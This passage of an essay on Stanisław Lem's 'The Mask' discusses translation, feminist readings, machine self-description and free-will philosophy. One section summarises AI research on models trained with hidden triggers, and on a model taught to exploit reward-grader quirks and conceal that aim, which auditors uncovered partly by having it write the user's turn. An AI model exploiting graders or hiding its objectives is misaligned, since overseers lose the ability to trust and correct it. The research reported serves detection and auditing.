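Kandel marked the change with pronouns instead. In his version the rush of gender is so violent "that her head spun and I shut my eyes" (p. 182), and a "she" receives language. Parker calls this jump from "I" to "she" schizophrenic and reads it as a split between the narrator's authentic self and the self others have made for her. The Polish has no such jump. Its narrator says that dizziness seized "me" and that language entered "me". This argument of Parker's therefore also depends on how Kandel solved a grammatical problem in translation.

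The correction strengthens Parker's main idea. If the narrator is still "she" after leaving the woman's body on the floor, her gender can't have depended on that body. It seems to be learned, as Parker says.

Her complaint about missing women is harder to judge. She quotes the French writer Hélène Cixous, who said that in men's writing a woman's turn to speak never comes. That fits "Solaris" better than "The Mask", whose only narrator is female. Friedrich also quotes the Polish scholar Magdalena Radkowska-Walkowicz, who observes that Lem gave the machine a more complex personality than the man. Parker could reply that the voice is still Lem's, and she does call the narrator a ventriloquist's machine. No passage in the story could settle whether a woman in the narrator's position would think as the narrator does.

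### Female machines and masked death

Lem couldn't say why he had made the machine a woman, but Carol Wald's work suggests a reason. According to Hayles, Wald places "The Mask" in a tradition of stories in which powerful men use female automata as tools against other men. In Fritz Lang's film "Metropolis" (1927), for example, the master of the city has an inventor give a robot the face of Maria, whom the workers trust, and sends it among them. The narrator of "The Mask" is likewise one man's tool against another. This reading relies only on the plot, not on psychoanalysis, but it explains the ball better than the hunt. A metal insect with a sting doesn't need to be female, yet the physician finds women's histories wired to its core.

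Friedrich traces the image of the mask back much further. He compares the narrator to Death walking beside its victim in old pictures of the dance of death, and quotes a folk rhyme that the Jesuit Kuligowski included in a poem of 1699. In the rhyme, a young man meets an elegantly dressed lady in a mourning mask. He kisses her perfumed glove and declares his love, then takes off the mask and finds a skull with bare teeth. Kuligowski meant to remind his readers that sin and death lie beneath worldly pleasures. Arrhodes makes much the same discovery in the narrator's bedroom, but what he finds is the king's work. Friedrich's example supports Parker's reading because it shows that Lem turned a centuries-old figure into a manufactured weapon.

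The two critics disagree about what lies under the last mask. Parker finds the machinery of power beneath the woman, whereas Friedrich thinks the machinery is also a mask, with a human being beneath it.

### The story in communist Poland

Friedrich calls Arrhodes a dissident and compares him to Montag, the fireman in Ray Bradbury's "Fahrenheit 451" who has to flee from a mechanical hound. A Polish reader in the 1970s could have thought of dissidents in Poland. In *The Censored Voice*, a student essay from the University of Toronto, Parsons (2020) connects the narrator's search for herself with life under a party that tried to decide what it meant to be Polish. Parsons argues that people can form their own identity only when they understand what influences them and how. Parsons also quotes a line from the monastery, where the narrator hears that she can't appeal to the law because "the law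 is the King's" (p. 227).

The comparison doesn't fit the narrator's false memories. The propaganda Parsons describes promoted a single, indivisible nation, while the king's builders give the narrator several pasts without settling on one. Parsons also believes that Lem used science fiction to get around the censors, but she wrongly says the story first appeared in "Mortal Engines", the American collection. It had already come out in Poland and the Soviet Union, so the censors of both countries had let it through. Perhaps they were misled by the fairy-tale kingdom, or perhaps they saw nothing in it about their own governments. Lem gave the king torturers and control of the courts, but nothing that identifies him with one regime.

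## Can a machine find out what it was built to do?

In his preface, Lem first asks whether an artificial being could come to see its purpose as forced on it. In the story, the narrator does, but her makers gave her much of this knowledge ready-made, and some of what she works out for herself doesn't follow from her evidence.

### Tests at the ball

Lem's story opens with the assassin moving along an assembly line on her back. The first thing she learns about herself is her outline, which she gradually feels out against the noise and fire of the world beyond it. She can already move, but she knows it isn't time to, without knowing why. Much of her later knowledge also takes the form of instructions without reasons.

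In the ballroom she recognises the king at once and is puzzled that she has no doubts about it. Halfway across the floor, she also knows the names of all the ladies. She suspects that she is dreaming and thinks of testing this by grabbing somebody by the nose, which would do no harm in a dream. She finds that she can't do it, as though an invisible barrier stood in her way. The test is sensible, but the result doesn't tell her much, because a well-brought-up young lady would feel the same barrier as a machine with a rule against making a scene.

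She also notices that she knows everyone in the room and nobody knows her, except perhaps the king, which is a much better clue. A woman who had lost her memory might forget her own life and still remember how a court works, but she wouldn't learn strangers' names by walking past them. Somebody must have supplied the names, and the king is the right person to suspect, though she doesn't draw that conclusion yet.

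The narrator remembers several girlhoods, and she reasons that nobody can have more than one past. Since she can't tell which is hers, she goes back to the idea that she is dreaming. Then the orchestra starts playing, the dancers set off like rocks down a mountainside, and she decides that nothing could be more real.

The narrator is right that at most one of her contradictory pasts can be true, but she assumes that one of them must be, when they might all be false. Asking which feels most real wouldn't help her. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short accounts of events from their childhood, including an invented one about getting lost in a shopping centre. About a quarter of the adults came to remember the invented event, at least in part. The dancers may convince the narrator that the ballroom is real, but her memories could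 still be false.

In *Czy można być wielością naraz?* ("Can one be many at once?"), Rosochacka reads the story as a search for a coherent identity. The narrator tries to separate her own history from "prosthetic memories" that others have implanted in her. This describes her aim well. She may make so little progress at the ball because she hasn't yet found a memory she trusts enough to compare the others with.

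### The eye that can't look inside

The narrator remarks that nobody can turn an eyeball round to look into the skull (p. 194), which is why she can't settle the question by looking inward. Just as better eyesight wouldn't let an eye see the brain behind it, thinking harder won't help her find out what she was built to do.

The image rules out only one way of finding out. People have learned much about the inside of the skull by dissecting bodies and studying the effects of injuries. An eye can also see its own front in a mirror, and the narrator eventually uses both a mirror and a blade.

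Lem had already made a similar point about human beings in "Summa Technologiae" (1964), his book about the future of technology. He describes each person as a device that its owner can use without knowing how it works. The brain is the device closest to us, yet introspection has been a poor guide to its workings. If he is right, the narrator's blindness may come simply from having a mind, rather than from a precaution the king's builders took.

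She does find indirect evidence. The unnatural calm of her reasoning makes her suspect her own thoughts (p. 199), and a woman shut in that carriage ought to be frightened. But people sometimes report the same cold clarity after a car accident, so her calm doesn't prove that anyone separated her thoughts from her feelings on purpose. She also can't fully trust her suspicion, since it is itself one of the calm thoughts.

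Another of her arguments from that night is weaker. If she were the king's property, she asks, how could she know it (Polish edition, p. 21)? She assumes that an owner would hide this from his tool. But prisoners know they are in prison, and their guards don't mind as long as the doors stay locked. The speech lock already prevents her from telling Arrhodes, so the king may not care what she knows. Buck places this question during the chase, when doubt is replacing her delight in her perfection as a hunter, but the page number puts it before the gardens, when she has no idea that she can hunt. So she already suspects on the first night that the king owns her.

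The narrator trusts logic more than any of her memories and calls it her authentic genealogy (p. 22). Her makers must have supplied her reasoning too, and a flaw in it would have been an excellent way to mislead her. Still, she has some reason to prefer it, because she can recheck an argument for mistakes but can't go back to a granite tower to see whether she ever lived there.

### A memory that no lady would have

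Her memory of the assembly line differs from her other memories because it fits none of the ladies she might be. At first she supposes that her makers couldn't have arranged things otherwise (p. 196), and only later thinks that they should have wiped it.

She hopes to use the memory as well as learn from it. She says she can't build anything of her own from pieces that don't fit together unless she finds some lopsidedness in the existing design, "chinks I might penetrate", so that she can tear it open and get to the core (p. 202). A memory that her makers forgot to remove, or couldn't, looks like such a chink.

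Her memory of the assembly line is probably genuine. The builders, who invented girlhoods to support her disguise, could presumably have invented a factory too, but they had little reason to plant a memory that undermines the disguise. Courts often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it for a similar reason, since people seldom invent things against their own interest. The argument fails only if the builders wanted her to find out what she was, as they might have if they were counting on her to rebel.

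Even if the memory is genuine, she can learn from it only that somebody manufactured her, not why, since a factory could make dancing partners as easily as assassins. It also gives her no access to her program. It may have helped her at the mirror, though, where she recognises the metal shape inside her and calls it "again myself" (p. 213). "Again" makes most sense if she has been that thing before, and that could only have been on the assembly line.

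### From what she is to what she is for

She learns about Arrhodes differently. Before the ball ends, she understands more clearly than he does that she is his fate in a terrible sense, and that nobody can ward it off (Polish edition, p. 16). That night she thinks that they were made for each other (p. 20), which is a lovers' cliché, though she was literally made for him.

She infers little of this. It comes to her as the ladies' names did, which is no more a discovery than a soldier reading his orders. She does discover how much the program allows her to do. She says that in the gardens she explored the limits of her freedom, groping for them in broad daylight (p. 25). She keeps trying to say the forbidden words to Arrhodes and learns which ones she can't say.

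Buck compares this method to reconnaissance by combat. An army that can't see the enemy's positions may attack just to find out where the fire comes from. He thinks the narrator, too, can learn what her program contains only by acting and seeing how it reacts.

This method has limits even with very simple machines. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that, for any finite series of tests on a machine, a different machine could have given the same results. Suppose, for example, that a machine stores a number in 40 bits of memory, adds one to it every second, and lights a lamp only when all 40 bits are 1. If it starts at zero, the lamp will stay dark for almost 35,000 years, and until then no one watching the lamp could distinguish the machine from one whose lamp never lights.

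The narrator's sting may also depend on a condition, such as Arrhodes being awake and within reach. She can't test this without creating that condition and risking his death.

At the mirror she looks inside herself instead of testing, and learns more than she has from all her attempts to speak. But she can't repeat or undo what she does there. Moore also described a small machine whose starting state no single experiment can reveal, because each test that separates some of the possible states makes others impossible to tell apart. The narrator has a similar problem, because once she has opened the woman's body, her love fades and the hunt begins, and she can no longer find out what the woman would have done if left alone.

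Buck thinks that her vague sense of constraint becomes a clear awareness of her task only during the chase. By then she has known most of the facts for some time. Until the mirror scene, though, being Arrhodes's "fate" could have meant that she would betray him or break his heart. When she sees her metal body, she learns that she is there to kill him.

### What a finite automaton can know about itself

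In his preface, Lem presents the assassin's difficulty as the technical problem of how a finite automaton can describe itself. Even for a tiny machine, the answer depends on what the description has to contain.

Take a machine with three bits of memory and no input. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and suppose that it goes through them in this order:

000 → 001 → 010 → 011 → 100 → 101 → 110 → 111 → 000

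A full table of the machine's moves gives the next state for each of its eight states. Each entry takes three bits, so the table takes 8 × 3 = 24 bits, but the machine has only three bits of memory. Adding memory widens the gap, because a machine with n bits needs a table of n × 2ⁿ bits, which is 10,240 bits for a 10-bit machine.

Yet a short rule reproduces this machine's whole table exactly: add one, and return to zero after seven. Most tables have no such rule, because there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. A table of this size can be filled in 2²⁴ ways, or nearly 17 million, and at most about one in 500 of those tables can have a description of 14 bits or fewer. But engineers work from plans, so a machine that somebody designed probably has a short description. The king's builders must have had a description of the narrator far shorter than her full table, and in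 principle she could have one too.

Even the short rule doesn't fit inside the counter, which uses all three of its bits for counting and can't read a sentence. To store and read its own description, a machine needs extra memory and parts, which the description then has to cover too. Parker has a similar worry about people, that trying to find out how far our programming extends may lead to an endless retreat into ourselves.

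A machine can finish describing its own rules because they don't change while it writes them down. Some other self-descriptions are endless. The American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English ground. It would have to show itself, including the smaller map on it, and so on for ever. A mind that tried to record everything happening in it, including the recording, would have the same problem.

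In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could use such a description to build a copy of itself. The machine carries a tape of instructions and uses it twice. First it follows the instructions to build a new machine, and then it copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine. The tape never has to contain a description of itself. An English sentence can do something similar:

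Write down the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it ends up with the sentence they started from.

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a general result of this kind, his recursion theorem, in 1938. Let g be any computation that takes the text of a program, e, and some other input, x. Then there is a program with text e such that

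φₑ(x) = g(e, x)

where φₑ(x) is what that program produces when it receives x. So whatever a programmer would like to do with a program's text, some program does it with its own. Kleene put no limit on memory, and a finite automaton has one, but a large enough automaton can still hold its own rules. The technical form of Lem's problem therefore has an encouraging answer.

This doesn't solve the narrator's problem, because she couldn't work out what she is for from her code alone. "Add one, return to zero after seven" describes the counter completely, but a café might use the same counter to give every eighth customer a free coffee, and a factory might use it to pack bottles in boxes of eight.

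A machine's behaviour can also be hard to predict from its code. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all to see whether it ever does a particular thing. Sometimes the rules offer a short cut, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, for programs without a memory limit, no general method can determine such facts about behaviour from the code.

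Suppose the narrator had woken in an empty field with a complete, readable printout of her program. She might have learned that she would follow one man's scent and sting him, but she wouldn't have learned whether he was a murderer or a philosopher, or whether a judge or a resentful king wanted him dead. To see her purpose as forced on her, she has to know something about the court as well as herself.

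The supercomputer in Lem's later "Golem XIV" (1981) is much better informed than the assassin. The American military ordered it for strategic planning, and its lectures to scientists include one called "About Itself". Golem knows who built it and why, but it can't know what a larger version of its own mind would be like without becoming one.

### Language models that report on themselves

Researchers can now test a version of this question on language models, programs that learn to write by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit examples. This training can give a model tendencies that nobody has described to it. The researchers don't mention Lem, so the analogy with his narrator isn't theirs.

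Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the chosen answer was always the riskier one, though the examples never stated this pattern. When they asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself with words such as "bold". Models they had trained to write insecure computer code reported that their code was insecure. The models couldn't see their earlier choices when they answered, so they weren't working out their tendencies by watching themselves act, which is what the narrator has to do.

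Betley's team also trained models to behave in a certain way only when a particular signal appeared. These models could sometimes detect that they had a hidden trigger, but they couldn't name it when asked directly. On her way to the castle, the narrator similarly knows that something in her may act when she reaches Arrhodes, but not what would set it off.

A model may also have an aim and hide it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model invented documents about 52 supposed quirks in the programs that grade AI answers, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of these quirks, and it also exploited the other five. They then trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams tried to discover its aim without knowing what to look for. The three that could examine the model's internals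 and training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed.

The successful teams were in a better position than the monastery's physician, who could open the machine but had no record of how she was built. Like the speech lock, the model's secrecy didn't cover every way of speaking. The researchers could get the model to reveal its aim by having it write the user's side of a conversation. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, followed up with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked directly.

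These experiments don't show whether a model can observe its own internal activity as it happens. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when none had been added. Opus 4.1 was among the best models tested, but it is old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Even 20 per cent is more than the narrator's image of the eye suggests.

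Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the case of the narrator's blush. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The narrator disowns her blush because she finds no embarrassment to go with it. If her builders had installed the embarrassment too, she might never have questioned whether the blush was hers.

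## Do installed desires and unpredictable acts leave room for free will?

In the gardens, the narrator assumes that a feeling she traces to her builders can't be her own, though it might be. She says that her love and a "venomous prick" have the same source, and that she therefore loathes them both (Polish edition, p. 26; p. 209 in Kandel).

The Polish word *ukłucie* can mean the jab of a needle or the sting of an insect. Buck takes it to mean the sting the narrator carries for Arrhodes, while Hayles takes it to mean the needle in the carriage. Hayles must be right, because the narrator has just been thinking about whatever pricked her in the night, and she doesn't yet know that she has a sting. So she is comparing her love, which gave her a desire, with a drug someone used on her, which took one away.

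Their common source gives her a good reason to examine her love, but it doesn't prove that the love isn't hers. A woman may get both her love of music and her fear of dogs from her father, and still be glad of the love and try to overcome the fear. The narrator's rule would also require her to disown her hatred of the love, since her builders made the mind that hates it.

Compatibilists think that a person can act freely even if causes determine every act, so they can't object to the narrator's desires just because those desires have causes. They have to explain which causes would stop a desire from being her own. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have all worked on this problem, though the comparisons with Lem's narrator are not theirs.

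### Wanting a different will

Frankfurt's best-known answer, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), distinguishes first-order desires (to do something) from second-order desires (to have some other desire). In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider summarises a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

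His main example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict craves the drug but also wants to leave it alone, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he acts on the craving instead, his will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants to have.

By the time the narrator confesses to the monk, she is very like this addict. She has an urge to kill Arrhodes and a wish to spare him, and she wants the wish to decide what she does. For Frankfurt, having a will with this structure is what makes someone a person, and the structure doesn't require a biological body. During the night runs, when she has no opinion about the urge that moves her, she is closer to a wanton.

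Frankfurt's account also suggests that the urge to kill may not be hers, because she has rejected it. It would be just as foreign to her if a fever had caused it instead of the king's workshop. But she doesn't reject it consistently. On her last run, part of her would like to kill Arrhodes of her own accord, out of resentment. Frankfurt describes another addict who is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. This man's will isn't free either, since he would take the drug even if he wanted to resist, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it of his own free will because he has made the craving his own. If the narrator fully embraced her resentment, she could make the king's urge her own in the same way.

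She might also get what she wants without being free. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that people whose will matches their wishes can still feel their lack of free will if they know the match is "only a happy chance". If the narrator spared Arrhodes because her sting had rusted, she would get her wish without controlling what she did.

In 1975 the American philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still a desire, and asked why it should represent what the whole person wants. The objection is stronger in the narrator's case, because her builders may have installed both the urge and her wish to disown it. She suspects that they installed her hope of freedom. A third-order desire wouldn't help, since they could have installed that too.

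Frankfurt thought that people can end this series by identifying with one of their desires so decisively that no further question arises. He didn't think it mattered where the desire came from. In another essay from 1975, he contrasted a manipulator who controls someone like a marionette, producing each state separately, with one who installs a stable character or program and then leaves it alone. He held that a person manipulated in the second way could still be responsible for their actions.

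On Frankfurt's view, the narrator's wish to spare Arrhodes is hers if she stands by it, whoever put it there. But she can hardly stand by it wholeheartedly while she suspects that it is a trick, so her suspicion does more to keep the wish from being hers than the fact that it was installed.

### Pereboom's manipulated murderer

Pereboom thinks the source of a desire matters a great deal. In "Living Without Free Will" (2001) he imagines that Professor Plum murders Ms White for his own advantage, and gives four versions of how Plum came to do it. The right-hand column adds the closest match in Lem's story.

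| What lies behind the murder | Closest match in "The Mask" |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists made Plum and steer his reasoning from moment to moment | The needle, which acts on the narrator in the middle of a revolt |
| Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, then left him alone | The narrator's program |
| His family and community trained him strictly to reason that way when he was too young to resist | Arrhodes, if Parker is right that his culture programmed him to court a lady |
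| Ordinary causes, going back to before his birth, fix what he does | Anyone at all, if every event has causes that fix it |

In all four versions, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He endorses the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt requires. No irresistible impulse drives him, and he would have acted differently given strong enough reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame when neuroscientists are steering him. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next could make Plum deserve it. In that case, an ordinary murderer doesn't deserve blame either if causes beyond his control fix what he does.

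The narrator differs somewhat from Plum, who approves of the desire that leads him to kill. If her program made her sting Arrhodes against her wishes, most compatibilists would excuse her even without Pereboom's argument. His argument matters more for the desires she endorses, such as her wish to spare Arrhodes. It implies that she deserves no credit for her mercy if the builders' work and later events determined that wish, and that the monk deserves none for his kindness to her if similar causes determined it.

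In a 2008 paper, the compatibilist Michael McKenna runs the argument backwards. He starts with the ordinary person and says it isn't obvious that this person lacks responsibility just because every act has causes. If no step between the versions makes a difference, then it isn't obvious that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility either. Many readers find this hard to accept about a man whom neuroscientists are steering, but it is easier to accept about the narrator, who spends months on the road thinking for herself.

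### Why an agent's history might matter

Other compatibilists reply that manipulation does make a difference, because it matters how the agent came to have the desire. Mele's "Autonomous Agents" (1995) describes two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. The two women now want the same things equally strongly and approve of wanting them. Mele thinks Ann is in charge of her life in a way that Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and revise her own values.

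The needle bypasses the narrator in much the same way. She has decided to refuse, and the needle takes away her refusal without giving her any reason to change her mind. The calm that follows is therefore not her own, and in this it resembles Beth's new enthusiasm.

Her love is a harder case, because her builders prepared it before she had any values or judgement for them to bypass. A later example of Mele's, from "Free Will and Luck" (2006), fits her better. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, so she works out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about, and makes that egg. The man, Ernie, grows up normally, thinks the matter over and does what Diana intended.

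Nobody brainwashed Ernie, yet many readers doubt that he acts freely. If he doesn't act freely, compatibilists have to explain how he differs from anyone else whose acts are determined by prior causes. Mele regards this as a serious challenge to compatibilism, but he doesn't claim that it succeeds.

Like Ernie, the narrator exists for the sake of one future event. But Ernie had thirty years to accept some of his parents' values and reject others, whereas she starts as an adult with memories of several false girlhoods. If a person's history matters to free will, she has very little history at the ball, and her love for Arrhodes has none.

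She has more of a history by the time she reaches the monastery. Her urge to hunt came with the metal body, but her wish to spare Arrhodes developed after she heard rumours about him and thought about what he deserved. Someone who thinks that history matters can therefore count the wish as more her own than the urge, even though her builders made both possible. Just as a teacher can show a child how to add without deciding the answer to each sum, the king's builders could have given her the ability to judge people without deciding how she would judge Arrhodes.

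They might have decided that too. If she would have taken pity on Arrhodes whatever she heard about him, her pity doesn't depend on her judgement, and she is in much the same position as Beth. Readers can't rule this out, because Lem never shows what she would have thought if the rumours had described a torturer.

### The needle and the man who waits

Another of Frankfurt's thought experiments seems at first to describe the narrator's carriage. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacks the common belief that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. He imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to do a particular thing but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits to see what Jones is going to decide. He might be able to tell from Jones's face, if it always twitches before one of the two choices. If Jones is about to decide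 against what Black wants, Black will change Jones's decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain.

Jones, for his own reasons, does what Black wants. He couldn't have done anything else, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened.

The needle, like Black, intervenes only when someone strays. Unlike Jones, the narrator does stray, so the needle intervenes. Frankfurt's verdict on Jones depends on Black never stepping in, so it gives no reason to hold the narrator responsible for abandoning her revolt. Frankfurt thinks coercion excuses people when it is the reason they act as they do, and the needle is the reason her revolt ends.

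The needle is also slower than Black, who would act before Jones had made up his mind. Critics of Frankfurt point out that even Jones must be able to give some sign that he is about to choose differently. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to make anyone responsible. The narrator has much more freedom than that, since she revolts openly before the needle stops her.

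Her builders interfere more than Black in another respect, because they supply her reasons for acting, while he leaves Jones's alone. Nothing forces her to let her fan fall at the ball, but her builders prepared the attraction that makes her want Arrhodes to come over.

The closest parallel to Black would be a program that used the sting only if the narrator held back. If she had such a program but killed Arrhodes out of resentment before it had to act, she would be to blame by Frankfurt's reasoning, even though he would have died anyway. Her blame would be much harder to judge if her resentment and the program pushed her at the same time. Frankfurt considers a man who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and admits that it would be very difficult for anyone to know whether the decision or the threat moved him.

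A program like this would leave the narrator able to deserve blame for killing Arrhodes, but it would never let her spare him.

### What the monk's argument proves

The monk doesn't ask where the narrator's desires come from. His reason for calling her his sister seems to be this:

1. The narrator honestly doesn't know what she will do when she finds Arrhodes.
2. The monk doesn't know what he would do in a comparable trial either.
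3. Beings who share this ignorance are equal before Providence.
4. Therefore the narrator and the monk are equal before Providence.

The monk never states the second premise, but he needs it, because her ignorance can't make them equal unless he shares it. To show that she is free, he would also have to add that he is free himself and that anyone equal to him before Providence must be free too. A reader who thinks the monk is programmed too could accept the same four steps, add instead that he isn't free, and conclude that she isn't either.

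The monk would probably say that he has free will, but he gives no argument for it here. Even if she is his equal before Providence, that probably doesn't mean she has free will too. Christians usually regard a newborn baby and an adult as equal before God without supposing the baby can make the same choices.

Not knowing what she will do can't make her free on its own either. A man may not know whether he will faint at the sight of blood, but fainting isn't a free act. Freedom also doesn't require this ignorance, since a mother can be certain that she won't poison her children and still feed them freely.

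The narrator's ignorance is more like the man's. She has made up her mind about Arrhodes but doesn't trust herself, like an addict leaving a clinic. When she says "I don't know," she is being honest about her doubts, but those doubts don't show that she has any self-control.

### Porridge or prunes

A better argument connects freedom with a different kind of ignorance. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, set it out in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). He wanted to show that people's choices can be real even if their brains are machines that obey physical laws without exception.

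In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knows everything about the chooser's brain predicts porridge and tells the chooser. But hearing the forecast changes the brain it was based on, so the chooser can now take the forecast as an invitation to think again. If the observer revises the forecast to allow for this effect, he must also allow for the effect of the revised forecast, and so on without end. MacKay credits the basic logical point to Karl Popper.

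MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, admits that some forecasts can stay accurate after the person hears them. If reading a forecast about your breathing makes you breathe faster, a scientist can include that in the forecast. But the scientist can't do this for the part of the brain that will take in the forecast, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the forecast is supposed to produce. MacKay says that a true statement is one that anybody would be right to believe. Believing the detailed forecast would make it out of date for the chooser, so it isn't true for the chooser. Choosers can rightly believe that they have a decision to make and that nobody will make it for them.

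MacKay's limit has a different cause from the narrator's ignorance of her program. If she read the king's plans, she could lose that ignorance, but the limit would remain. The limit also makes self-prediction harder than self-description, because a forecast of a machine's next act can influence that act.

Suppose that someone tells the narrator whether she will spare Arrhodes or sting him. Call the forecast p and her response to it f(p). A forecaster who speaks the truth needs a p for which

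f(p) = p

and with two possible acts there are only four ways in which she could respond.

| Her rule | If told "You will spare him" | If told "You will sting him" | Which forecast comes true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare | Spares him | Spares him | "Spare" |
| Always sting | Stings him | Stings him | "Sting" |
| Do as forecast | Spares him | Stings him | Either |
| Do the opposite | Stings him | Spares him | Neither |

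The narrator can prove every announced forecast wrong only if she always does the opposite. If she goes along with forecasts, she makes them come true, but MacKay (1970) can reply that she didn't have to accept them. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* uses "unconditional assent" for the assent people owe to a claim, like it or not, once they accept the data and theory behind it. Astronomers can ask for it when they predict an eclipse, because the eclipse will happen whether or not anyone believes them. The narrator doesn't owe this assent to a forecast that comes true only if she goes along with it.

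A narrator who always stings, by contrast, would be right to believe the forecast, since nothing she thought about it could stop her. MacKay classes such acts as involuntary, along with blinks and sneezes too far along to stop. The narrator's blush and her wit at the ball are almost certainly involuntary too. Nobody knows which line of the table describes her when she reaches Arrhodes. If she will sting him whatever anyone tells her, she isn't free by MacKay's test, however uncertain she feels beforehand.

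### Is a contrary machine free?

An engineer could easily build a machine that reads a forecast of its own output, either 0 or 1, and prints the other digit. No one could give the machine a correct forecast, but hardly anyone would say that it had free will.

A listener, Major C. W. Hume, asked MacKay whether a computer program could reproduce the situation. MacKay agreed that it could reproduce the logic, but he thought a computer only handles the symbols of beliefs and doesn't believe anything, so nothing could be true or false *for* it in the way his argument requires. This answers the example of the contrary machine, but it means unpredictability alone can't make anything free, because the chooser must also have beliefs.

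MacKay's answer doesn't necessarily exclude the narrator. He also denied that brains believe anything, because he thought only persons do. So she could qualify if there is a person in the metal body, just as there is in a human body. The monk takes her for something like a person when he says he believes her confession.

Hume raised another possibility that resembles the king's plot. An observer might calculate that a stubborn man, if told he will choose porridge, will choose prunes "out of cussedness". The observer then tells the man he will choose porridge and privately writes down prunes. MacKay replied that the observer couldn't claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. That saves MacKay's argument, but it doesn't help the stubborn man, who does what the observer expected while thinking he has defied the prediction. The narrator's plan to defy her fate at any price has the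 same weakness.

### What if the king says nothing?

The king doesn't have to tell her any forecast. MacKay concedes that a silent observer could predict a choice correctly if the brain is fully determinate, though the observer would need to know every detail of the brain and everything that could affect it before the choice. Even a narrator who always does the opposite of what she is told she will do would be predictable in this way. If someone tells her that she will sting Arrhodes, a silent observer who knows her rule can write down "spare" and be right.

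MacKay doesn't think this makes the choice less free. He argues that the chooser still has the power to prove the forecast wrong, and that the observer "is only denying you the opportunity". This is convincing about the porridge, because the chooser could easily have picked prunes, but less so about the narrator, because her power to spare Arrhodes is what is in doubt.

Takács goes further than MacKay and argues that no omniscient predictor can exist, even as an abstraction outside the physical world. If so, nobody could know everything about the narrator in advance, but the king needs to know only whether Arrhodes will die.

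The king also had the narrator built so that his prediction would come true, which makes him more like Mele's Diana than MacKay's silent observer. The observer is like someone who knows an honest friend well and predicts that she will refuse a bribe. The friend is no less free, because the prediction has no effect on her. Likewise, if the king knows what the narrator will do, his knowledge doesn't make her less free, but having her built to do it might.

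## What the ending shows about resistance

Whatever the king foresaw, the narrator leaves the monastery with conflicting intentions. She guesses that her listeners want to know what she truly intended on the last run, and admits to wanting both to kill Arrhodes by her own choice and to save him, so that she might win his admiration or at least recover herself (pp. 231–232 in Kandel).

All of this requires Arrhodes to be awake when she reaches him. If he is already dying, killing him hardly counts as a choice, and if he can't see her, he can't admire her for rescuing him. His admiration matters because, as Hayles notes, she links it to her hope of recovering herself.

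She hasn't given up killing either. Near the castle she searches herself for a sign of whether she will kill "only one man" (Polish edition, p. 47). The phrase suggests that she already expects to kill one man, presumably a captor, and wonders only whether Arrhodes will be the second. If she resists anything at the end, she resists killing Arrhodes in particular.

### The men who took Arrhodes

Buck considers that the two men may serve the king, whether by plan or at short notice, but also offers two explanations in which they act for themselves. They may be rescuing Arrhodes, or they may have kidnapped him for profit and can blackmail him or extract his secrets by threatening to hand him over to the machine.

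Buck declines to choose one explanation because he thinks doing so would go against the idea of the story. But what happens at the castle makes some explanations more likely than others. By then only one captor is still alive, and Arrhodes kills him in a fight but is fatally wounded himself. People seldom fight their rescuers to the death, so a rescue is plausible only if Arrhodes misunderstood what the men wanted. It is also hard to believe that the king sent them to raise Arrhodes's hopes before the execution, since the machine couldn't execute him if one of the king's own men killed him first.

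A kidnapping for profit is consistent with both the fight and what the monk tells the narrator at the monastery. In Hayles's summary, he says the kidnappers mean to use Arrhodes's fine mind as their tool. The narrator's pursuit makes this easier for them because it leaves Arrhodes in need of protection. If this reading is right, neither the king nor his assassin arranged the death on the stairs.

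It would also make Arrhodes the only character who openly resists in the last scene. His resistance leads to his death, but his captors never get to use his mind. The narrator, if she resists at all, does so by standing still.

### On the stairs
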